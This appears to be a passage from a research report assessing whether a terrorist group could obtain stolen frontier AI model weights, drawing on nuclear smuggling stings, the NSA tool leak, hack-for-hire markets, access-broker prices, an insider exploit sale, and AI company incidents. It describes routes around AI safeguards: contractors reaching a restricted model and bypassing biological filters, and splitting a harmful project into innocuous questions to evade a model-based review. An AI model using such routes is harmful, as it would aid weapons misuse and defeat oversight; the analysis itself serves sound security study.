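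The Commission found that the price of $1.5 million, more than $3 million in today's money, did not deter Osama bin Laden. That exceeds the $1 million RAND assigns to an operation by a criminal syndicate. Al-Qaeda was prepared to pay it for a single item, from a seller it had no history with, because the item might help it kill a great many people. Another group seeking mass casualties could presumably be persuaded to spend a similar amount on a frontier model if it believed the same about the model. It might receive a fake, however, since a fake model could easily come with an official-looking seller and convincing labels, as the cylinder did.

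### When the other side is the police

In most later attempts to sell nuclear material to terrorists, the buyer was an undercover officer. In early 2006 Georgian police arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian trader who had brought about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi and wanted $1 million for it. The buyer, who had claimed to represent a Muslim organisation, worked for the Georgian authorities. Four years later two Armenians took 18 grams to the same city and met an undercover officer posing as an Islamist. Both batches were genuine but far too small for a bomb.

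A 2015 Associated Press investigation by Desmond Butler and Vadim Ghirda described four similar operations in Moldova over five years. In one, a middleman wanted his uranium to go to a buyer from the Middle East who would use it against Americans. In another, a smuggler offered radioactive caesium for 2.5 million euros to a fake buyer who he believed was from Islamic State. The sample he delivered was much less radioactive than he had promised.

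In other stings, the police pose as the seller. *Operation Sphinx*, an account by the US firearms and explosives agency ATF, describes the case of Diaa Mohsen, an arms trafficker connected to terrorist and organised crime groups. Mohsen told an undercover agent that he wanted Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for a Pakistani intermediary, who planned to pass them to the Taliban and bin Laden. Good Morning America describes a Kentucky sting in which two Iraqi refugees thought they were sending machine guns and Stingers to al-Qaeda in Iraq. The FBI ran the whole shipment and filmed them handling the weapons.

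None of these operations is evidence of a working market, because the police supplied one side of each deal. The nuclear smugglers had something to sell, but investigators never publicly identified a real terrorist buyer. The missile buyers had no real missiles to pass on to the customers they had in mind. Critics sometimes say that stings create crimes that would not otherwise happen. That objection could apply to the Kentucky case, since the two men had no other visible way to get a Stinger, but it applies less well to Khintsagov, who had found his uranium without police help.

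Stings deter even people who are never caught in one. A thief who wants to sell something rare to a terrorist group has to ask around, and so does a group that wants to buy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in five of the people a buyer approaches is an informer or an undercover officer. A buyer who has to approach five people to find a real seller has about a 33% chance of avoiding the police (0.8⁵), and one who has to approach ten has about an 11% chance. Because of this risk, a few well-publicised stings can make a market among strangers very unattractive. A buyer who already knows the right person avoids this risk, as the Sinaloa cartel may have done.

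Police could run a sting more easily with stolen weights than with uranium, because an undercover seller needs no dangerous material and can pose as a thief from anywhere in the world. But Georgia could seize Khintsagov's uranium and imprison him, whereas a real seller of weights may live in a country that won't arrest him and may have kept other copies.

### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

The closest precedent for a leaked frontier model is probably the loss of hacking tools by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the tools to prove it had them and offered the rest at auction. It promised to publish everything if the bids reached a million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. By January 2017 it had collected about ten bitcoin, worth less than $10,000.

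The tools the Shadow Brokers auctioned were real, and some were extremely powerful, but hardly anybody would pay for them, partly because losing bidders wouldn't get their money back. Buyers also couldn't tell what was in the locked files, and any government that wanted them had to wonder who was selling. The Shadow Brokers later offered more material through a monthly subscription. One person who said he had subscribed complained online that he had received a single tool of little use to him.

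On 14 April 2017 the group gave away its most valuable set of hacking tools. The set included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the company had fixed only a month before. Twenty-eight days later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to some 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya also used EternalBlue and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Both governments attributed that attack to Russian military intelligence. Ordinary criminals used the same tool to infect computers with software that mined cryptocurrency or stole bank logins.

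The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a group it called Buckeye had used versions of some of these tools from March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers had published anything. American prosecutors and other researchers have connected the group to China. Symantec thought Buckeye might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it.

No government or major security firm has publicly traced an attack with the leaked tools to a terrorist group. The Cipher Brief suggested in 2017 that the tools could help jihadist hackers, and that criminal groups might hack for extremists, knowingly or not. EternalBlue became so common that investigators never identified most of its users, so a few sympathisers may have tried it unnoticed, though evidently not in any attack comparable to WannaCry.

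The EternalBlue leak is weak evidence that terrorists would not use a leaked model. The best-known jihadist hackers, the United Cyber Caliphate, fell silent in the same month that EternalBlue came out, so hardly any terrorist hacking group was left to use it. The leaked tools were also useful only for breaking into computers, which mass-casualty actors have seldom cared much about, and operating them took skill. A language model takes instructions in plain English and can help with many tasks besides hacking.

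Microsoft's patch also protected any computer it was installed on from EternalBlue, and the tool lost value every month. Nobody can issue a patch that removes a leaked model's capabilities, so the model would lose its importance only as legal models caught up with it.

### Who got what they wanted

Sorting the cases by outcome gives a fairly clear pattern, although some of the entries are much better documented than others.

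| Case | What was wanted | Supplier | Price | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khalid Ibrahim, 1998 | US military secrets and software | Young hackers | $1,000 to one of them | Failure, possibly a sting |
| Philippine hackers, arrested 2011 | Income from telephone fraud | Four hackers | Commission | Delivery, if the police were right about the funders |
| Islamic State, 2015 | Details of US personnel | Ardit Ferizi, a volunteer | No known payment | Delivery |
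| Sinaloa cartel, 2018 or earlier | An FBI official's contacts | Hired hacker | Not public | Delivery |
| Provisional IRA, before 2000 | Officers' home addresses | Contract hackers | Unknown | Delivery, on thin evidence |
| Aum Shinrikyo, to 1995 | Chemicals and laboratory equipment | Ordinary companies | Normal prices | Delivery |
| Aum Shinrikyo, to 1995 | A nuclear warhead | None found | Several prices noted | Failure |
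| Al-Qaeda, about 1994 | Uranium | Sudanese officer | $1.5 million | Fraud |
| Georgia and Moldova, 2006–2015 | Sale of nuclear or radioactive material | Smugglers | $1 million in the 2006 case | Stings, with no known terrorist buyer |
| Stinger buyers in the United States | Anti-aircraft missiles | Undercover agents | Varied | Stings |

The groups that got what they wanted were mostly after things that many people could supply, such as laboratory equipment, addresses and phone records. When a group wanted something that only a few people in the world could supply, it met a swindler or a police officer, or found no seller. Stolen model weights are similarly rare as long as only one thief has them, but many people could supply them if copies spread.

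These are only the cases that somebody discovered, and some kinds are easier to discover than others. Stings become public because the police want a trial and a press conference. Frauds usually stay secret because the victim can't complain, and the one against al-Qaeda became known only because a member who had stolen from the group changed sides. Successful purchases are the hardest to discover. The public learned about the Sinaloa cartel's hacker about seven years after the FBI did, and only because an auditor used the case as an example.

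Suppose the known cases consist of six stings, one fraud and two deliveries, and that every sting becomes public but only one fraud in ten and one delivery in five. The true numbers would then be six stings, ten frauds and ten deliveries. Deliveries would make up 38% of all cases, compared with 22% of known cases, and frauds would make up 38% instead of 11%. Nobody knows the actual rates of discovery, but on these assumptions buyers both succeed and lose their money more often than the known cases suggest.

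The record may also contain errors that overstate the threat. Police, prosecutors and journalists all have reasons to call an ordinary hacker a terrorist, and the Philippine arrests and the 1998 approach may both be examples. Without them, there would be even fewer cases in which a terrorist group tried to pay for hacking.

The significance of a gap in the record also depends on what the buyer would do with the goods. A group that had secretly bought a working nuclear weapon would probably have used it by now, so thirty years without a nuclear terrorist attack is decent evidence that no group has bought one. Aum's purchases of chemicals became obvious when it used them to attack people. But a group could use a stolen model for years to plan, write and do research without exposing the purchase, and even after an attack investigators might find no sign that a model had helped.

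## Test purchases and market data on hacking services

Researchers who pose as customers can count failed attempts to buy hacking services, which rarely appear in court cases. Some sellers never reply, for example, and others take the money and disappear. Researchers have tested the cheapest kind of hacking this way, and journalists have approached more expensive firms. Security companies also track adverts for access to company networks, which give a rough idea of prices but are weak evidence of what buyers get.

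### Hiring someone to hack an email account

In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) tried to hire hackers to break into the Gmail accounts of invented people. They gave each victim a mailbox full of altered business emails, a website, and a spouse or colleague. Google cooperated with the study, so the researchers could see every attempt to log in. Each account had two-factor authentication, so logging in required a code from the owner's phone as well as the password.

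The researchers used a new false name for each purchase and asked 27 services, most of them Russian-speaking, to hack a total of 34 accounts. Ten services never replied and nine refused the job. Three were frauds that asked for payment but did no work. Only five attacked an account, and three of those logged in. A fourth obtained a password, took an extra payment to get past the phone code, then stopped answering.

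A buyer who picked a service at random therefore had a one in nine chance of finding one that could deliver. Most of the other services wasted the buyer's time but not its money. Eight services accepted the job, and five of them made a real attempt. These sellers were much more honest than those in Herley and Florêncio's example, in which 80% of the stolen card numbers are worthless.

The researchers paid between $307 and $460 for each account that a service broke into. Advertised prices were unreliable, and one service that advertised $123 charged $383. Two-factor authentication made the work harder and more expensive. Several services said they couldn't continue without the victim's phone number, and one raised its price from $307 to $690 when it discovered the extra protection. Another service's advertised price for a Gmail account tripled between early 2017 and October 2018, and the researchers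 suspect better defences were part of the reason.

These results overstate how well the hackers do against real targets, because the researchers played the victims and sometimes handed over the phone codes themselves. Google also searched its records for real people attacked by the three successful services, and found 372 accounts in seven months of 2018. The attackers produced a valid code for only 34% of the accounts that required one by text message. The success rate among everyone targeted would be lower, because Google could only detect attempts to log in and so missed people who ignored the deceptive emails.

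Four of the five services that attacked an account asked for nothing in advance, and four said they would accept escrow. They can wait to be paid until they succeed because an attempt costs them very little. A service that charges $383 and succeeds once in three attempts earns about $128 per attempt, and it can reuse the same emails and software on the next victim. A crew attacking an AI company would struggle to afford these terms because each attempt would cost much more.

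The experiment is good evidence that strangers will do small hacking jobs for an anonymous customer. A terrorist group that wanted one person's private emails could probably buy them, after some failed attempts. It would be less likely to succeed against an AI company's staff. The researchers point out that physical security keys stop this kind of attack, and a company can issue one to every employee.

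### Firms that hack for corporate clients

More expensive hackers work for private investigators, whose clients are companies, lawyers and rich individuals. For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry*, two reporters set up a fake London investigation company, posed as retired British spies and flew to Delhi. A hacker named Tej Singh Rathore told them he charged $3,000 to $20,000 per email account, roughly eight to fifty times what Mirian and colleagues usually paid. He might spend weeks studying a victim before sending a message.

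Rathore was trying to win a client, and he exaggerated. He first claimed to have hacked more than 500 accounts, then lowered the figure to 100 when the reporters asked for comment and said he had been "blowing my own trumpet". He also admitted some failures, including an attempt to hack the email of a murdered Canadian billionaire.

Another hacker, Utkarsh Bhargava, asked for $10,000 to $15,000 a job. He said EgyptAir's poor security had made it easy to take the airline's passenger lists. He said that before that he had worked for a company close to the Indian government and attacked other countries' ministries, with three months to get results from each. He later told the reporters that he worked only on defence. If his first account was true, some hackers who have attacked government targets also take private clients. But he described attacking ministries with a government's backing, and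 a private client can't offer the same protection.

Documents are better evidence than sellers' claims. *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022), a Reuters investigation, used a database of emails sent by Indian hackers. The database contained more than 80,000 emails to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020, according to Candid.Technology's *Indian mercenary hackers are swaying global lawsuits*. Security teams at Google, Mandiant and LinkedIn compared the database with their own records and linked the hacking to three Indian companies.

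Most clients seem to have wanted an opponent's documents for a lawsuit. HSToday's *How Mercenary Hackers Sway Litigation Battles* says Reuters counted 35 legal cases in which the hackers tried to get one side's documents, and Tech Monitor adds that the targets included at least 75 American and European companies. Hacking for private clients was a real business that lasted for years, but a list of emails sent doesn't show how many accounts the hackers got into. An executive's mailbox is also a much easier target than a company's most valuable files.

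Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes similar businesses in India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, which also mostly break into email and social media accounts. One group of Indian hackers has also tried to steal logins for government organisations and for Amazon's cloud service. A cloud login is closer to what a thief of weights would need, because many AI companies train and run models on cloud servers. But a stolen login only lets the thief do what its owner is allowed to do, and at SL3 hardly anyone at the company can copy the weights.

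The largest fee in this reporting is the $1 million that a private investigator allegedly paid the Indian firm CyberRoot to hack opponents of the Gulf emirate of Ras al Khaimah, according to a case in London's High Court. The investigator and the firm both deny that the money was for hacking. If the allegation is true, a private client has spent as much on hired hackers as RAND assumes a criminal syndicate would spend on an operation.

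### What access to a company network costs

Initial access brokers break in first and look for a buyer afterwards, so they can offer access they already have. Two security firms, Rapid7 and ZeroFox, track their adverts on criminal forums. The figures below come from Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, which reports Rapid7's data for 2024.

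| Source and period | What brokers were offering | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid7, second half of 2024 | All access on three forums | Average just over $2,700, with 39% at $500 to $1,000 |
| Rapid7, second half of 2025 | All access on five forums | Average $113,275 |
| Rapid7, second half of 2025 | Access on one invitation-only forum | Average about $6,400 |
| ZeroFox, early 2023 | Lower-tier access | Average about $1,427 |
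| ZeroFox, first quarter of 2026 | Lower-tier access | Average below $500 |
| ZeroFox, 2026 price guide | Administrator's control of a company's network accounts | Average about $8,167 |
| ZeroFox, 2026 price guide | Access to a large company or a critical industry | $50,000 to more than $100,000 |

The price of comparable access almost certainly rose less than Rapid7's average price, which went up more than fortyfold in a year. Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample. One of them, which is fairly open to new members, had 221 of the 530 threads and by far the highest prices. If Rapid7 averaged over every thread, the average on that forum must have been around $260,000. Among the forums already in the sample, asking prices rose sixfold on one and halved on another.

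A few very high asking prices can also distort an average. If 99 sellers ask for $2,700 and one asks for $11 million, the average is about $113,000, although an ordinary buyer can still pay $2,700. Rapid7 acknowledges that the expensive forum had a large effect, but still concludes that brokers have become greedier and are finding weaknesses in bigger organisations.

ZeroFox found nearly the opposite. Median prices for every type of access had fallen over three years, and companies with at least $100 million in revenue made up 30.6% of listings in 2025, down from 38.1% in 2023. The median is the middle price, so one extremely high asking price hardly changes it, and ZeroFox's finding is therefore the better guide to what a typical buyer would pay.

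All of these figures describe adverts, although Infosecurity Magazine calls the listings "sales", as ZeroFox often does. A broker may never find a buyer, or may accept much less than the asking price. The final price can also be higher than advertised. An auction can end well above the "base price" that Rapid7 records, and when Mirian and colleagues paid for hacking, one final price was three times the advertised one. Some brokers advertise on more than one forum, so a researcher could count the same access twice. Some adverts are surely fraudulent. Even the victims' revenues, which brokers use to justify their prices, come from the brokers' own research.

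Fewer brokers now advertise in public. ZeroFox counted 620 listings in the first quarter of 2025 and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026, a fall of 40%. It attributes much of this to police action against large forums and thinks sales of the most valuable access have probably moved to private channels. Listings that mentioned private or encrypted messaging rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, which fits such a move. But ZeroFox also believes some ransomware groups have started breaking into companies themselves, which would reduce listings even if no sales had moved to private channels.

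A move to private sales would put a terrorist group with money but no contacts at a disadvantage, because brokers would offer their best access to customers they already knew and leave strangers with the cheaper access. The market also seems to depend on very few sellers. On the invitation-only forum, two accounts had posted 79% of the threads that Rapid7 analysed.

Private sales also make the market hard to measure. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years quietly collecting about 1.3 million posts from a closed hacking forum, knowing that it would ban any account it caught doing this. Few researchers can spend that long, so most published prices come from the places that are easiest to watch.

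### Vendors that say they sell only to governments

Commercial spyware companies sell tools that the customer operates, and they often say they sell only to governments. Undercover reporters have tested this claim, though not by posing as terrorists.

For Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets*, a reporter at a trade fair in Prague asked First Wap, a phone-tracking company, about selling to a private mining firm. The mine's supposed owner was under sanctions and wanted to follow environmental protesters. First Wap's executive said he could "go to prison" for arranging such a deal but kept discussing it. IJ4EU's *Surveillance Secrets* adds that the company's executives talked about using shell companies to reach sanctioned buyers, and that corporate investigators had already used the tool for private clients. First Wap replied that there had been misunderstandings and that its executives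 had only described what was technically feasible.

Cluley's *Selling spyware, making millions, breaking sanctions…* discusses an earlier Al Jazeera investigation in which firms were prepared to break sanctions to supply surveillance equipment to authoritarian governments. In both tests, sellers who knew that a deal was illegal looked for a way to make it happen. However, sellers who discuss a deal may not deliver the product, and a terrorist group would alarm them far more than a sanctioned businessman.

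A vendor's rules also matter less if its product leaks. Bhargava claimed to have the source code of Pegasus, powerful phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and sent the undercover reporters a copy. A researcher at Amnesty International confirmed that it was Pegasus code in "deconstructed" form, though NSO denied that the code had leaked. To use it, a hacker would have had to repackage it and build a system to receive the stolen data. The code would have been useless to a buyer with no technical staff, and the same may also be true of stolen weights.

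### The executive who sold to a Russian broker

Peter Williams's crimes are probably the closest precedent for an insider selling guarded model weights. Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was its general manager. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to selling eight stolen tools to a Russian exploit broker. The broker says it resells to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025). In February 2026 a US judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison (Infosecurity Magazine, *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*).

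According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, Williams contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a contract for about $240,000. A later contract promised $2 million for a single tool, in line with a price the broker had publicly advertised. It isn't clear whether the broker knew who he was. The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and court documents confirm that he received at least $1.3 million.

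The broker paid the first instalment once it had checked that a tool worked, and promised more if the tool kept working. Software makers regularly fix the flaws that such tools exploit, so the broker needed updates from Williams. Williams wanted the later payments, so each had a reason not to cheat the other. Weights don't need updates, so a thief who had delivered them would have nothing left to withhold if the buyer refused to pay the rest. Williams may also have trusted the broker with the first tool because it had a public price list and an established business, neither of which a terrorist group could offer.

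Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had permission to use the network and copied the tools to a portable drive without setting off an alarm. When the company learned of a leak in October 2024, it put him in charge of its investigation. He sold another tool in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft.

Isolated storage is part of RAND's SL4, so it is worrying that isolation alone did not stop a senior employee from stealing hacking tools. Model weights are much larger than a hacking tool, so copying them should be easier to notice, unless the thief is responsible for checking the alarms.

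Background checks might not have stopped Williams either. In Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he blames anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money problems. These can develop long after a company vets and hires someone.

Williams quickly lost control of what he sold. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but kept selling. The US government says the Russian broker resold stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user", whom it didn't name. The US Treasury announced sanctions on the broker and several associates on 24 February 2026 (*Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, 2026). One associate is believed to belong to Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware.

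No public evidence shows that any of the tools reached terrorists. But within about three years, tools that an American company had made for a few allied governments had reached a Russian dealer, at least one unknown customer and possibly people close to a ransomware gang. Stolen weights could spread similarly, and a terrorist group would then be several sales away from the original thief.

Williams looked for a buyer himself, but criminals also approach employees. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla worker in Nevada $1 million to help put malicious software on the company's network. The worker told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the Russian later pleaded guilty. In 2025 a criminal claiming to represent a ransomware gang offered the BBC reporter Joe Tidy a share of any ransom in return for access through his work laptop, and Tidy published the story. We know about these offers because the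 employees reported them, so they don't show how often people accept. They show that criminals will make large offers to people they barely know, and that they risk being reported to the police when they do.

### Would a seller turn a terrorist group away?

*Beneath the Surface* (2024), a study by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and counterterrorism centre (UNCCT), investigated whether terrorists buy from cybercriminals. The researchers searched the dark web and encrypted messaging channels, consulted police and security firms, and surveyed counterterrorism agencies. They found reports of terrorists buying ordinary contraband online. For example, the weapons used in the 2015 Paris attacks and a 2016 attack in Munich allegedly came from dark web sellers. But the researchers had too little information to establish whether terrorist groups buy access to company networks.

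The researchers therefore studied a broader group, hackers with political, religious or social motives. Many of these hackers use paid services, especially for denial-of-service attacks, and some sell them. The researchers conclude that terrorist groups probably buy such services too, and that their lack of skill is no longer a good reason to consider the threat low.

The first part of this conclusion is plausible for denial-of-service attacks, which are cheap and take no skill to order, but much less so for difficult break-ins. The study found only limited evidence of politically motivated hackers using ransomware services, and a political hacker who knows the criminal forums has contacts that a jihadist group may lack. The researchers stress that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the purchases never happen. Seized computers and cryptocurrency payment records might settle the question,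 but the researchers had access to neither.

Criminal forums have rules about who may trade. Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond* describes forums that ban cheats and rank members by their reputation, the age of their account and the money they can put up to cover disputes. Administrators ban people to protect their own interests, according to ReliaQuest's *Why do users get banned from cybercriminal forums*. The UN study adds that ransomware developers often forbid their partners to attack certain kinds of institution, though partners don't always obey. These rules cover cheating and the choice of victim, but they don't require a seller to find out what a customer believes.

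Sellers of small hacking jobs probably couldn't recognise a terrorist customer. Mirian and colleagues used false names and dealt with the sellers entirely by email. The services asked for information about the victim, such as the names of associates, but the researchers mention no questions about the buyer. Rathore often didn't know who his final client was, because he was hired through a private investigator. The UN study calls hackers' motives "often indistinguishable", and the same must be true of their customers' motives when the job is breaking into a single mailbox.

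A seller asked for a frontier model's weights would probably suspect that the buyer was a rival company or a foreign government before suspecting terrorists, since companies and governments have more obvious reasons to want a model and more money to pay for it. Some sellers would refuse because they feared a powerful victim, and others might ask for a higher price.

Sellers do watch for the police. In Delhi, a retired brigadier who ran an investigation firm was suspicious of the reporters' story, and his colleague stressed that the firm did no hacking. In *Rational Choice on a Hacker Forum*, Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues tested for similar caution among buyers by posting fake adverts for stolen account details. Adverts warning that somebody was monitoring the accounts attracted fewer views. After a police operation against an illegal market, the forum also removed more of the risky adverts.

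Sellers' fear of the police therefore probably does more to keep them from serving terrorists than any rule or moral objection. But it doesn't help when the seller doesn't know who the customer is, and a chain of middlemen can hide the customer's identity.

### From an ordinary company's network to guarded weights

Low prices for network access don't show that access to an AI company is cheap, because brokers mostly sell what they happen to find. In Rapid7's 2025 sample, government bodies were 14.2% of the victims, retailers 13.1% and information technology companies 10.8%. If brokers chose at random among 100,000 organisations, ten of which held frontier weights (both figures are invented), there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of 530 adverts offered access to any of the ten.

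The real chance could be lower, because AI companies defend themselves better than most retailers, or higher, if a broker targeted them or got in through a supplier. ZeroFox expects more attacks in 2026 on suppliers that have access to many customers' networks. A broker who got into a leading AI company would know what the access was worth and would probably offer it privately to a rich buyer, such as a state.

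Someone who buys a login to a company's network still has to carry out the attack. ZeroFox says that ransomware crews can do this within hours of the purchase, because the broker has already done what might have taken them weeks. But these crews can profit from locking any computers they reach or stealing any embarrassing files, while a thief of weights needs one particular set of files, which the company has good reason to keep apart from everything else.

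Even administrator control of a company's ordinary accounts, for which ZeroFox reports an average price of $8,167, may be of limited use for stealing model weights, since at SL3 the weights sit behind separate controls. That price is less than 1% of RAND's $1 million budget for an operation by a criminal syndicate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ZeroFox's is for access to a typical company and RAND's is for an operation against a much harder target. But the gap suggests that most of the cost is in the work the buyer still has to do after getting access from a broker.

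A terrorist group could pay a second set of criminals to do that work. It would then need a broker with the right access, a crew with the right skills and enough trust among all three to keep the plan secret. Reporters and researchers have found each of these services for sale separately, at least against ordinary targets. They have not documented anyone buying them together and getting a company's most closely guarded files. Williams took such files from Trenchant, but he already had permission to use the network that held them.

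## Incidents at AI companies: what has been taken, leaked and offered for sale

Peter Williams sold a defence contractor's hacking tools, but there is no public case of an insider selling a frontier model. AI companies have still lost a good deal of material, sometimes in a break-in but more often through a contractor, a customer or their own mistake. The table lists the main public incidents by what was lost.

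| Date | Company | What left | How it left | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Weights and source code | Break-in | Free online |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Data (staff discussions) | Break-in | No known sale |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights (LLaMA) | Someone posted a copy meant for researchers | Free online |
| January 2024 | Mistral AI | Weights (Miqu) | A customer's employee posted a copy | Free online |
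| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic | Use access without biological filters | Company's mistake | None, and the users were paid contractors |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code (Claude Code) | Company's mistake | Free online |
| By April 2026 | Mercor, a supplier | Data | Break-in | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use access (Claude Mythos Preview) | Through an outside vendor | No known payment |
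| May 2026 | Mistral AI | Source code | Infected developer's device | $25,000 asked |

No leading developer in the table lost the weights of a model it had kept in-house. Meta and Mistral had already given copies of their models to outsiders, and NovelAI was a small company.

### Hobbyists with a restricted model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity work (Kachwala, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*).

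The people who reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model don't seem to have been professional criminals. *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026) describes a channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used the contractor's access and guessed where the model was, with help from information about Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had taken this information from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with training data. The group apparently benefited from a theft it had no part in, because the stolen data had leaked.

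The forum's members succeeded, unlike the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies. One member already worked for a supplier. Aum Shinrikyo got into Mitsubishi's research centre in much the same way, through an employee who belonged to the cult.

The group got use access. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, and it could cut the users off once it knew about them. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. That seems right, but it also makes the case weak evidence about the theft of weights. A company has to give many people use access for a model to be useful to customers, but it can limit access to the weights to a few people. Lindner also concluded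 that China must already have got into the model, but the only evidence he gave was that hobbyists had managed it.

Anthropic later disclosed what may be the same incident. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They used models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took weights. The dates fit the forum case well, since the announcement and Bloomberg's report were exactly two weeks apart, but Anthropic didn't mention a forum in its disclosure.

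Either way, Anthropic learned of the access from other people. It reacted very quickly once it knew, but the people with access had talked to Bloomberg, and a terrorist cell would presumably not have done so.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

The larger disclosure in Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 was a gap in the company's own safeguards, with no attacker involved. Anthropic runs separate filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

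Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors by applying to do red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic at the time.

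For a terrorist group, this access would have been a cheap substitute for a stolen model. The group would not have needed a hacker, a seller or computers to run the model, and the vendor would have paid the group's member a wage. It was still worse than having the weights, because the models' refusal training presumably remained in place and the access ended when Anthropic found the gap. The group would also have needed to know that the filters were off, which Anthropic did not know until then.

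When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

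This is fairly reassuring, but the check was weakest where Anthropic thought an attacker was most likely to be. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, a single malicious conversation among them had about an 8% chance of being sampled (30/378). The search also depended on an AI model recognising harmful questions, and a careful attacker could have split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

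Anthropic did revise its earlier assessment, saying that its February rating of the risk from its models in this area should have been "low" rather than "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the change as a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. Other developers also use contractors, but none has published a comparable review, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic was unusually careless or unusually open.

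### Mistral's code for $25,000

Source code leaks more often than weights, sometimes by accident. In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers both this leak and a complaint that Chinese companies had misused access to Claude, through networks of accounts, to copy its abilities. Neither the leak nor the alleged copying exposed Claude's weights.

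The best-documented attempt to sell an AI company's property came two months later. TeamPCP, a loose group of hackers, had spent months hiding malicious code in free software that other programmers build on. In May 2026 the malicious code reached Mistral. Soon afterwards the group advertised about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. It asked for $25,000, negotiable, and promised to sell to only one buyer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It invited Mistral to be that buyer and said it would release the files for free if nobody bought them within a week.

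Mistral confirmed a breach but played down its importance. It told journalists that the hackers had got into a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software packages it gives to customers. It said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that the hackers had not reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the problem to one developer's device. The company closed that investigation on 14 May, and the advisory doesn't mention the files for sale.

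The two sides had opposite reasons to exaggerate. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the advert included no samples, only a list of names that looked like those of real internal projects. Some referred to training and running models. TeamPCP told buyers to check its identity against its earlier attacks, so it was asking them to trust its reputation instead of testing what it was selling.

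The files can't have included a large model, because the whole archive was only about 5 gigabytes. Mistral 7B, a small model that the company gave away in 2023, takes up about 14 gigabytes. The advert described code and didn't mention weights.

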